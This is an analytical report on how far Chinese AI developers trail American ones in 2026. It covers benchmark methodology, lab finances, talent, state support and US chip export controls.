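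CAISI estimates a longer lag. It tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI combined tests of cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, weighting each field equally. Every 200 points on its scale triple a model's odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times V4 Pro's. V4 Pro's score was closest to that of GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that scored 749.

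CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to be ahead, so its methods deserve a close look. It committed to its benchmarks before it had the results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly. These are good safeguards against bias, but they don't settle whether cybersecurity, where DeepSeek did badly, should count for a fifth of the total.

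CAISI and Epoch AI found capability gaps of roughly the same size, although CAISI puts the lag at eight months and Epoch AI at four. Epoch AI describes its 8-point gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI found DeepSeek level with GPT-5 when GPT-5.5 was already available. Some of the difference in months probably comes from how the two organisations count them.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. AISI measured only cybersecurity skills, although news reports have sometimes presented the result as a general one. It gave each model five attempts at 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst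 might manage to ones that need an expert. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks without human help. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best American model even when it was new. So DeepSeek's lag on this harder test was longer than the headline range. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

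The shortest of these lags comes from Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Artificial Analysis judged it comparable on its index to GPT-5.5, released in April, so Moonshot was only about three months behind by that measure. China did much worse in November, when Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 18 points below Claude Fable 5.2, or 19 if Kimi's score was 46, as listed on Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* page. Neither gap converts neatly into months, because the November version of the index includes few older American models.

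### Why a 3% gap can be a seven-month lag

By some measures, Chinese models look almost level with American ones. On LiveBench in the autumn of 2026, DeepSeek's best model was 2.8% behind Anthropic's. Stanford University's AI Index has put the gap between the two countries at about 3%.

A made-up example shows why they needn't. Suppose the best American model in January has a capability of 3, and its successor in August has a capability of 4. The best Chinese model in August has a capability of 3, so it is seven months behind. All three models take an easy test, with tasks of difficulty 0, and a hard one, with tasks of difficulty 4. CAISI's formula gives these scores:

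| Model | Capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, January | 3 | 95% | 27% |
| American, August | 4 | 98% | 50% |
| Chinese, August | 3 | 95% | 27% |

In August the Chinese model is 3 points behind the American one on the easy test and 23 points behind on the hard one, though the lag is seven months on both. The gap is small on the easy test because the models already solve almost all of it, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. The difference is easier to see in the failure rates on the easy test, which are about 5% for the Chinese model and about 2% for the American one.

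CAISI's results have the same pattern. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics but well behind it on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. Both models scored 96% on one mathematics competition, and they were three points apart on each of two others. On PortBench, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

LiveBench's top scores are further from 100, so saturation may not explain all of the small gap between American and Chinese models on it. But LiveBench averages several kinds of task, and some of them may be close to saturated.

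Percentage gaps mean even less on scales such as Elo, which rates models by how often they win against each other. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the Moonshot model an Elo of 1,543 for office work, 2% below Claude Fable 5's 1,574. But the starting point of an Elo scale is arbitrary, so subtracting 1,000 points from every model's score would raise that gap to more than 5% without changing any predicted win rate.

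### Why a lag doesn't predict when China will catch up

A seven-month lag means that today's best Chinese model is about as capable as an American model from seven months ago. American developers have made progress since then, so the lag doesn't mean that China will catch up in seven months.

Whether Chinese models catch up depends on their rate of progress as well as their current lag. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. If Chinese models are 8 points behind and also gain 14 points a year, they stay 8 points behind. If they gain 20 a year, they draw level after 16 months. If American progress stopped completely while Chinese models kept gaining 14 points a year, they would draw level in about seven months, assuming Chinese developers don't need new American models to learn from.

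A lag in months can shrink while the gap in capability grows if the leader speeds up, because each month then covers more progress. This may have happened in 2026. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap should take about seven months to cross, but Epoch AI measured a lag of four. Its way of counting steps could explain part of the difference, and faster American progress some of the rest. The website Globaia puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, about 20 points above Gemini 3 Pro a year earlier.

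In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an American model from February. But in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warns that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. The lag could lengthen quickly if the methods behind the jumps are hard to copy, even if Chinese developers do no worse than before.

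### What makes the lag look shorter or longer

Public tests leave out models that American companies don't release publicly. Outsiders couldn't score Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, for example, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Publicly available American models may also score lower than they could. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks to an older, weaker model. Other testers who used Fable 5 through its API received refusals, which some may have counted as failures. Both problems make the Chinese lag look shorter than it is. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, but there is no public way to compare them with the American ones.

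Developers can also make their models look better by choosing which results to publish, or by training for well-known tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about level with models two months old. CAISI, which included tests that DeepSeek could not have prepared for, found a lag of eight months. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis, however, ranked Kimi K3 below both models.

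Tuning can't explain every high score, though. Kimi K3's second place in office work came on a private set of tasks with thousands of files to read. The model also came first on AutomationBench-AA, which tests whether a model can carry out jobs across several business applications. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* states that the 657 tasks come from a part of the benchmark that its makers keep private. Moonshot couldn't have trained on the answers to either test. DeepSeek's poor results on private tests are good evidence that its own scores are inflated, but they don't show that every Chinese developer's are.

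The gap also depends heavily on the kind of work. Artificial Analysis publishes separate scores for six professional fields, and in early November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led the models it compared in all six.

| Field | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and operations | 61 | 58 | 3 |
| Finance and accounting | 59 | 53 | 6 |
| Medicine and healthcare | 58 | 52 | 6 |
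| Law | 58 | 49 | 9 |
| Economics | 62 | 51 | 11 |
| Engineering | 65 | 50 | 15 |

In medicine, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored one point higher than Claude Fable 5.1, which had been the world's top model at the start of September, but in engineering it scored seven points lower. The overall index gives half its weight to coding and science, so it probably shows a wider gap than an index for managers or doctors would. CAISI found a smaller gap in science than in programming. V4 Pro scored 74% on a set of expert-level science problems, slightly above Claude Opus 4.6 and five points below GPT-5.5. Knowing that a test covers science is therefore not enough to predict the gap, because Chinese models do well on written problems and less well on long computer tasks.

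Language is a less convincing explanation for the gap. Artificial Analysis tests mostly in English, but the best Chinese model also trailed Google's by 12 points in November on SuperCLUE, a Chinese project's test.

Price makes a bigger difference. Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use, not how much money it may spend, so their results don't reflect how cheap a model is. On cybersecurity tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one Claude attempt, a user could run the DeepSeek model more than 40 times. Repeated attempts help only where the user can tell which one succeeded, and they may not help at all if the task is too hard for the model. Still, for many buyers the practical gap is smaller than the measured lag. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated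 the open-weight models, because it didn't optimise its set-up for them.

### Kimi K3's fall from third to ninth

Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, with 57 points, for eight days after its launch in July 2026. On July 24, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which scored 61 and moved Kimi K3 to fourth, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026).

On August 6, Artificial Analysis (2026) improved its grading, which raised scores slightly. The unchanged Opus 5 rose from 61 to 63. By September 1, five American models scored 61 or higher, led by the new Claude Fable 5.1 with 66 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Kimi K3 could have ranked sixth at best, and later that month it ranked ninth.

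Kimi K3's fall in the ranking looks worse than it was. In late July only four points separated first place from fourth, so any good new model could push it down a place. The ranking also lists some companies more than once. Three of the five American models on September 1 were Anthropic's, and the others came from OpenAI and xAI. Among developers, Moonshot had slipped only from third to fourth.

But Kimi K3 also fell further behind the leader. If the new grading raised its score by two points, as it did for American models with similar scores, the gap to first place grew from three points in July to about seven at the start of September. The tests were almost the same, so this is a real change.

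Later comparisons are harder to interpret because Artificial Analysis replaced some of its tests with harder ones. As a result, its *Kimi K3 (Max)* page gave the model 44 points in early October, 13 fewer than in July. One of the harder tests was Terminal-Bench, in which models do programming and other work by typing commands. Kimi K3 solved 85% of the tasks in version 2.1 but only 12.6% in version 4.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* page.

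Harder tests spread the models' scores further apart, as in the example with the easy and hard tests. This must account for some of the growth from a 3-point gap in July to an 18-point gap in November, though we can't tell how much from the scores. Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 of the index on October 27 and has published no version 5 score for Kimi K3, the July model, at full effort, so it can't be compared with the November leaders on the same version. For comparisons over time, Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* page has a separate Progress Index, which estimates capability using item response theory and tracks the United States and China on one scale.

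## What brings Chinese developers into the field and what drives them out

More Chinese companies are starting to train their own language models than are giving up or narrowing their focus. None of the six start-ups once known as the "AI tigers" has closed, but two have moved most of their effort from general-purpose AI into medicine and business software. The number of leading developers depends on how many companies enter and leave, and on whether those that stay can afford to train the next model.

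### Free models make it cheaper to start

New developers can start from other companies' work, as early Chinese labs did with Llama. They can now study strong Chinese models too, often under looser licences than before. In 2024 Alibaba allowed only research use of its largest Qwen2.5 model, but in 2025 it released Qwen3 under a licence that permits almost any use, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out.

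*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 adapted versions to see how much developers can gain by adapting a published model. The six tests covered mathematics, science, following instructions and other skills. Within each size class, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official models. Their advantage was largest among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and shrank as the models grew.

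Kimi K3 is hundreds of times that size, so this route is much better for entering the market than for reaching the frontier. Free models also give some companies a reason not to train their own. A firm that only wants a good assistant for its customers can adapt Qwen for a small fraction of the cost of pretraining, and Skywork stopped pretraining language models. Open models therefore add many companies to a count that includes firms adapting existing models, but they may remove a few from a count limited to firms that pretrain their own.

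### Whether US restrictions pushed China towards open models

Jin and colleagues also asked whether Chinese programmers turned to open models when the United States tightened its technology policy. They counted "forks" in public records from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A programmer forks a project by copying it into their own account, usually to change or build on it.

The study covers four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip export controls of October 2022, their expansion in October 2023 and their revision in December 2024. For each event, Jin and colleagues compared the surrounding weeks with the week just before it, and language-model projects with other software. Forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the group they associate with China, and by 0.012 in the American group. That is a difference of about one extra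 fork per project every eight weeks. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips.

Jin and colleagues describe this as an association, and there are good reasons not to read it as proof of cause. They didn't know where the programmers were, so they assigned forks made up to the end of the 17th hour of the day to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time. If the study kept to it, the "Chinese" hours run from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing, but they include the whole working day in Europe and the morning in New York, so a surge of interest among German programmers would be counted as Chinese.

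Other events could also have caused the rise. DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the four policy changes, and programmers would have copied projects related to it regardless of US policy. The comparison with other software rules out a general increase in GitHub activity, but not growing interest in language models. The CHIPS Act is also an odd event to include, because it mainly supported American chipmaking and research.

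Even if the effect were proven, it would be weak evidence about the number of leading developers, because very few people who copy a project on GitHub go on to train a frontier model. The study is better evidence about the pool of programmers Chinese labs can hire from and the number of people who improve and spread the labs' models.

### Xiaomi, Meituan and the technology groups

Some of the newest developers are large companies that fund AI with money from their other businesses. Xiaomi, which sells phones and more than a hundred other products, released its first MiMo models in 2025. Within a year, the models accounted for nearly a fifth of all tokens on OpenRouter, according to Gul.

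Meituan wasn't among the 19 Chinese labs that Interconnects ranked in the summer of 2025, but by December one of its LongCat models was only 22 points behind the best open model on Arena. LongCat-2.0 followed in June 2026. Meituan has also invested in its rivals Z.ai, before that company's stock market listing, and Moonshot, in May 2026.

The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares the latest entrants to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. The Chinese counterparts appear to be the games company miHoYo, Xiaomi and Meituan. Companies like these don't need to make money from a model straight away, because they already have customers and products that can use it, and their other income can cover years of losses.

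The older technology groups have far more to spend. Alibaba's capital spending was 123 billion yuan ($17 billion) in 2025 and Tencent's was 79 billion yuan, according to *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word* (Gordon, 2026). Alibaba spent nearly 40 times as much as Z.ai spent on research and development that year, though much of Alibaba's spending pays for data centres that serve other customers. Even Alibaba can't spend without limit, since this spending contributed to a 66% fall in its net income. ByteDance, which expected to spend $23 billion on AI infrastructure, is private and faces less pressure from shareholders.

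Xiaomi and Meituan have joined the competition but so far are not among the leaders. Neither came close to the best Chinese models on SuperCLUE in November 2026. Their entry shows that a rich company can build a respectable model within a year or so, but not that it can build a leading one.

### Researchers, electricity and data

The common belief that China's workforce will give it a decisive advantage has more truth in it than similar beliefs about its power supply or data, although returning emigrants matter less than their fame suggests.

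More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, and a growing number stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and favours caution about AI. Many of them trained at universities and with public research money, and Microsoft helped too. Of the 52 leading figures in Chinese AI in WireScreen's study, 16 had worked at Microsoft, most of them at the research laboratory it opened in Beijing in 1998. The 16 include the heads of StepFun and 01.AI. Four in five of the 52 have doctorates. A new Chinese lab can therefore hire experienced people who are already in China.

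Some prominent researchers returned to China, including Moonshot's Yang Zhilin and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu. But Qian cites research showing that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later. In 2025, people of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs do, and their shortage of compute leaves researchers less freedom to test ideas.

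The figure of 87 describes people who had already moved to the United States, so it doesn't measure how many graduates now stay in China. Few emigrants return, but China trains enough people at home to staff many labs. That makes it easier for new developers to enter the field, but it doesn't put Chinese labs ahead of American ones, which have larger staffs, more compute and a large share of China's own best researchers.

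China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Gordon reports that Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, roughly three times the projected demand of all the world's data centres. Qian replies that China has less electricity per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of it. These points are weaker than they sound, because data centres need spare power, which is what Goldman Sachs estimated, rather than a high national average.

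Qian's better objection is that electricity is of little use for AI without chips, and China is short of advanced ones. Cheap power makes less efficient Chinese chips cheaper to run, and would matter much more if Chinese factories could make enough of them. At present, it can't make up for the shortage.

China's surveillance systems and huge internet companies probably give its AI developers less of an advantage in data than some people think. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, according to Qian, and much of what people write in Chinese is inside apps such as WeChat that outside companies can't search. Internet companies have little reason to share this text with each other. Tencent may be able to use some of WeChat's data itself, but that would help it against other Chinese developers more than it would help China as a whole. Surveillance footage is also a poor substitute for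 the specialised tasks and examples that post-training needs, which Chinese labs still buy.

### What the state contributes

The Chinese government has helped open-model developers more by creating good conditions for them than by paying them directly, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. National plans have promoted open-source technology since at least 2017, and a more recent policy encourages universities to consider open-source work when they evaluate academics. The state has also helped build computing centres, and some local governments fund organisations that work with open-source communities.

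Public bodies are customers too. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems. This gives DeepSeek good publicity but may not bring it much money, because anyone can run its published models without paying the company.

Government contracts don't seem to explain Z.ai's recent growth either. In the first half of 2026, 86.5% of its revenue came from models that customers use over the internet, up from 15.2% a year earlier, according to *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026), an analysis of company accounts by the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. Revenue from models installed on customers' own servers, an arrangement that suits public bodies with strict security rules, fell by about a fifth.

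State investors matter more to some start-ups than to others. The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* (2026) cites two people with knowledge of StepFun's plans who described the company as heavily backed by state capital. At Moonshot, the largest of the government holdings mentioned earlier is the national pension fund's 7.4% stake in the Chinese operating company. A national AI fund owns just 0.28% of DeepSeek's operating company, but WireScreen reports that the fund is the only outside investor with a vote.

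Subsidies can also raise the number of developers by keeping weak companies in business. The government subsidises the industry's purchases of compute and energy, which helps unprofitable companies survive and keep cutting prices, according to experts cited in Semafor's *DeepSeek releases cheaper new AI model as China’s price war intensifies* (2026). It does so even though officials have warned technology firms against "involution", the Chinese term for competition that leaves nobody better off.

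Some government actions have the opposite effect. Many Chinese start-ups raised foreign money through holding companies registered in places such as the Cayman Islands. In early 2026 the securities regulator told some of them to undo this arrangement, and StepFun and Moonshot did so before seeking to list.

Selling a company abroad has also become riskier. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its registration to Singapore, and Meta bought it for about $2 billion in late 2025. Two of its founders were later banned from leaving China, Gordon writes. Manus was not a frontier developer, but investors who see no safe way to sell a company will be less willing to fund one.

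### The Hong Kong listings

Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on January 8 and 9, 2026. Z.ai raised HK$4.17 billion ($535 million) and MiniMax somewhat more, according to Brasil 247's *Chinesa StepFun capta US$ 717 milhões e supera IPOs de rivais*, which cites the Chinese business publication Caixin. That isn't much for a frontier developer. At the rate Z.ai spent in the first half of 2026, the money it raised would cover less than a year of research and development.

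The listings mattered more for the money that followed than for the money they raised directly. On August 6, Z.ai's shares stood at more than nine times their issue price and MiniMax's were up 80%, the technology investor Ling Xiao (2026) notes in *AI六小虎的分水岭*, an essay on the six tigers. MiniMax had just raised another HK$16 billion from new shares and bonds, more than three times what it had raised in its listing.

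Private investors also put in large sums. StepFun raised over 20 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to a Chinese technology news report, 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). That sum is about 17 times the revenue it expected for the whole year. Moonshot's valuation rose from around $4 billion in late 2025 to $50 billion in September 2026. By then it had confidentially applied to list in Hong Kong and hoped to raise $3 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say* (2026).

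More companies may soon have this option. In June the Shanghai stock exchange clarified how "high-quality" AI firms can list before they have much revenue (Shen, 2026, *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*).

But money from the stock market can disappear quickly. Z.ai's shares fell 28.5% on July 17, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. By the end of August, the company had lost nearly half its June peak value. If Kimi K3 caused the July fall, as the timing suggests, one start-up's success can make it harder for another to pay for its next model.

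The sums are also small by American standards. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round in February 2026, more than five times what Moonshot had raised in total by September.

### Falling prices

Demand for AI in China has grown enormously. Chinese systems processed 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, about 1,400 times as many as at the start of 2024, according to government figures reported by Gordon. Developers have earned much less from this growth than they might have, because they have kept cutting prices. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) reports that some cut their prices for online access by as much as 99% in the six months to November 2026.

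DeepSeek has been especially hard to undercut. It halved the price of its V4 Flash model in August and put off a plan to charge double at busy times. In a test by Artificial Analysis, a complex task cost $0.03 with V4 Flash and $3.15 with Claude Fable 5. Los Angeles Times' *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’* (2026) describes how a developer has little to offer if its model costs more than DeepSeek's without being better, or is worse at the same price. This is hardest on companies with neither the best model nor the lowest costs.

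Developers can cut prices without losing money because models also get cheaper to run. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reports that analysts expect further cuts for that reason and because the models are becoming more alike. But MiniMax's accounts suggest that competition is hurting its finances. MiniMax (2026) announced that its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its services) rose to 17.9% in the first half of 2026 from 12.1% a year earlier. Ling gives the margin for the whole of 2025 as 25.4%, which implies about 34% in the second half of that year, so the margin nearly halved in six months. Price competition is a likely cause, although higher costs for renting compute could have had the same effect.

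SiliconFlow is a more extreme case. It runs other developers' models and sells access to them, and has no model of its own to set it apart. For every yuan of tokens it sold in 2025, it spent 1.24 yuan on computing and other direct costs, according to *硅基流动背负亏损冲刺港股IPO* (2026), a report by the Chinese newspaper 经济参考报 on the company's planned listing. It also gave away 54 million yuan in vouchers, almost as much as its total revenue.

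Growth alone doesn't solve this problem. Serving one more user costs an ordinary app almost nothing, but every answer from an AI model uses computing time and electricity. Li Di, the founder of the AI company Nextie, told 北京商报 that selling access to models is therefore closer to the cloud computing business than to the consumer internet.

Some developers have escaped the worst of the price war. Alibaba, Z.ai and Baidu raised some prices in the spring of 2026. Moonshot charged about as much for Kimi K3 as Anthropic does for its mid-range Sonnet models, and the product was strong enough to find buyers. Even so, Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was only $300 million in June, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July. 80,000 Hours estimates that the combined revenue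 of China's six leading AI companies is about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's.

### The cost of the next model

A developer that stops improving its models soon loses customers, so it must keep paying for research and training. The published accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax show how heavy this cost is. The table uses figures from Ling, 北京商报, MiniMax and The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026).

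| Company and period | Revenue | Research and development | Research cost for each 1 of revenue | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, 2025 | 724m yuan | 3,180m yuan | 4.4 | 3,182m yuan |
| Z.ai, first half of 2026 | 954m yuan | 2,100m yuan | 2.2 | 1,964m yuan |
| MiniMax, 2025 | $79m | $253m | 3.2 | $251m |
| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | $117m | $297m | 2.5 | $293m |

MiniMax spent more on research and development in six months than in the whole of 2025. It says it updated its models more often and paid for more cloud computing to train them. Its revenue grew even faster, so research and development spending fell as a share of revenue, as it also did at Z.ai. If that continues, both companies could eventually pay for their research from their own revenue.

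Z.ai and MiniMax aren't close to making a profit yet. Compared with a year earlier, their adjusted losses grew by 12% at Z.ai and 111% at MiniMax. Their official net losses did narrow, as some headlines reported, but MiniMax's official figure includes share-based pay, listing costs and accounting losses from changes in the value of certain financial obligations. The adjusted loss leaves these out and is a better guide to the cost of running the business.

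MiniMax had $1.3 billion in cash at the end of June and raised about $2 billion more in July. The total would cover more than five years of losses at the first-half rate. But if losses kept doubling every year, the money would run out in 2028.

J.P. Morgan expects Z.ai to make an adjusted profit by 2028, The Standard reports. Analysts expect revenue of 5 billion yuan for 2026, which would require more than four times as much revenue in the second half of the year as in the first. The Straits Times also says the company is on course for about $1 billion in annual sales, but this would take very fast growth.

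### What became of the six AI tigers

In 2023, when investors were looking for a Chinese equivalent of OpenAI, all six tigers built general-purpose language models. By August 2026 they had very different businesses, as Ling's essay describes.

| Start-up | Main business in 2026 | Still competing in general-purpose models? |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi models and agents | Yes |
| Z.ai | GLM models, especially for programming | Yes |
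| MiniMax | Language and video models | Yes |
| StepFun | Models for text, images and sound, with a focus on phones and cars | Yes |
| Baichuan | Medical models and an AI family doctor | Mostly no |
| 01.AI | Software in which several AI agents do office work | Mostly no |

Four of the six still train general-purpose models, but only Moonshot and Z.ai are near the front of the Chinese field. MiniMax and StepFun were well behind them on SuperCLUE in November.

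Baichuan still trains models. It released a medical one, Baichuan-M4, in 2026, and Gul still includes the company among those with their own model families. 01.AI sells Wanzhi, a product that coordinates agents inside companies. Ling argues that these changes were sensible, because a hospital pays for more reliable help with decisions and doesn't care how many parameters a model has. Ling is an investor and judges the companies by whether they can earn money. Both companies may well do better this way, but neither is now likely to overtake an American lab.

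DeepSeek, which was never one of the six tigers, more than made up for the departures. Counting only the tigers would therefore suggest that the field was shrinking when its membership was changing.

The start-ups have not merged with one another, and the largest technology groups have bought stakes in them without taking them over. Alibaba is MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, with 12.6% of the listed group in August 2026. Such an investor can provide money in a bad year and is an obvious buyer if a start-up fails. But the founders of Moonshot and MiniMax still control their companies and could resist a sale.

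Consolidation has gone further inside the groups. In March 2026 Alibaba combined five AI units, including the team that makes Qwen, into one organisation under its chief executive. Alibaba now has fewer separate teams but still counts as one developer.

### The next two years

The number of Chinese companies with a competitive model of their own will probably stay high or grow until the end of 2028. Published models keep getting better, China trains plenty of engineers, and large companies in other industries can afford to try building a model. If Moonshot and StepFun list successfully, and Shanghai's exchange accepts companies with little revenue, more start-ups will be able to pay for another generation or two of models. Continued state subsidies would also prevent some companies from closing.

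These forces do less to raise the number of developers near the frontier. Each new generation of models costs more, and price cuts limit what developers can earn from the last one. The tighter US rules on renting chips abroad add to the difficulty, as would any successful effort to stop Chinese labs from training on American models' outputs. Newcomers would also have less to learn from if other developers followed Alibaba in withholding their best models. Three Chinese developers passed the 50-point cutoff on SuperCLUE in November 2026. In two years, the number passing an equally demanding test is more likely to be between two and five than to reach ten.

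Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for training from their other businesses, and DeepSeek's latest fundraising of about 100 billion yuan would cover Z.ai's current research budget for more than 20 years. Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun depend much more on investors' willingness to fund losses. If share prices fell sharply and stayed low, some of the four would probably follow Baichuan and 01.AI into narrower businesses. A large increase in chip supply would do the most to prevent this, because it would lower the cost of training models and serving customers.

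## How access to chips limits Chinese developers

Chinese developers have enough skilled researchers and electricity to compete at the frontier, but not enough advanced chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's chips with equipment from the United States and its allies, so the US government can restrict who gets the chips. Chinese companies rely on chips that are bought legally, rented abroad, smuggled or made in China. Together these are enough to train a good model, but not for everything else American labs do with their chips.

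### From fewer chips to a weaker model

The shortage limits research long before a lab trains its flagship model. Researchers first test new designs, mixtures of data and training methods on smaller models, and most of their ideas fail. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for these experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. A lab with few chips must test fewer ideas, or test them on models too small to give reliable results, so it starts its most expensive training run knowing less about what works.

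Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of chips a lab has, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a lab with 3.5 times as much compute might do research about 1.9 times as fast.

For the training run itself, a lab with half the computing power must also choose between halving the model's active size, halving the training text, cutting some of both, and taking longer. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of compute, does roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in training. A run of 10^25 operations takes about a month on 10,000 H100s and about four months on 2,500, by which time competitors have moved on to newer models.

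Reinforcement learning has made the chip shortage worse because the model must attempt each task many times, and each attempt uses chips much as answering a customer does. A lab that can't match American labs' heavy spending on this stage gives its model fewer attempts and shorter tasks. This may be one reason Chinese models do worse on long computer tasks than on written problems.

Developers also need chips to serve customers after they release a model. A developer without spare capacity must turn customers away, raise prices or take chips from the team working on the next model. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects these disadvantages to reinforce each other, because a country with more compute can train better models, serve more people and run the experiments that lead to further improvements.

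### Why one good model is easier than a strong industry

China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, judging by Epoch AI's estimates. If all of them could be used for a single training run, they would complete 10^25 operations in about three and a half hours, and fifty times as many in a week. China has far more chips than it takes to train any one model, but they are spread across dozens of companies, and most are used for experiments, serving customers or work unrelated to frontier models.

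This is why export controls do little to stop a determined company from training one impressive model but can still hold back the whole industry. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made this argument that spring, when it predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year. By Epoch AI's measure they didn't, but the distinction between matching a model and matching total compute is still useful.

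China could partly make up for its limited access to chips by pooling the ones it has. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagined the government putting two-thirds of the country's compute into a single national effort, which would have left the leading American project only modestly ahead. This would help one developer but leave the others with much less compute. Pooling existing equipment would also be hard. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes China's compute as scattered among many developers and prone to defects.

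### US controls from 2022 to the summer of 2026

The United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, and since then the American and Dutch governments have kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The US rules of October 7, 2022 went much further, covering sales of all chips above certain performance limits to any Chinese company, as well as equipment for making such chips.

Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for China. In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed much of this loophole by changing which chip measurements it used. The original rules restricted chips based on how fast they exchange data with each other, and the new rules used "performance density", or computing power for a given area of chip, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The new rules also required licences for shipments to more countries,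 to make resale to China harder. In December 2024 the government extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need.

Policy then became less consistent. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the H20, another Nvidia chip designed for China. It lifted the restriction in July, but by then Beijing had its own reasons to discourage imports, and it soon restricted the chip too. In December President Trump agreed to let China buy the much more powerful H200. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2026), a think tank, estimated that this could allow up to a million chips into China, with about four times the computing power of the chips that Chinese factories could produce that year.

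According to 80,000 Hours, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying foreign chips to protect China's own chip industry. Chinese policy therefore contributed to the country's 2026 chip shortage, along with American export controls.

### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them abroad. The rule that took effect on November 19 is mainly meant to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of compute.

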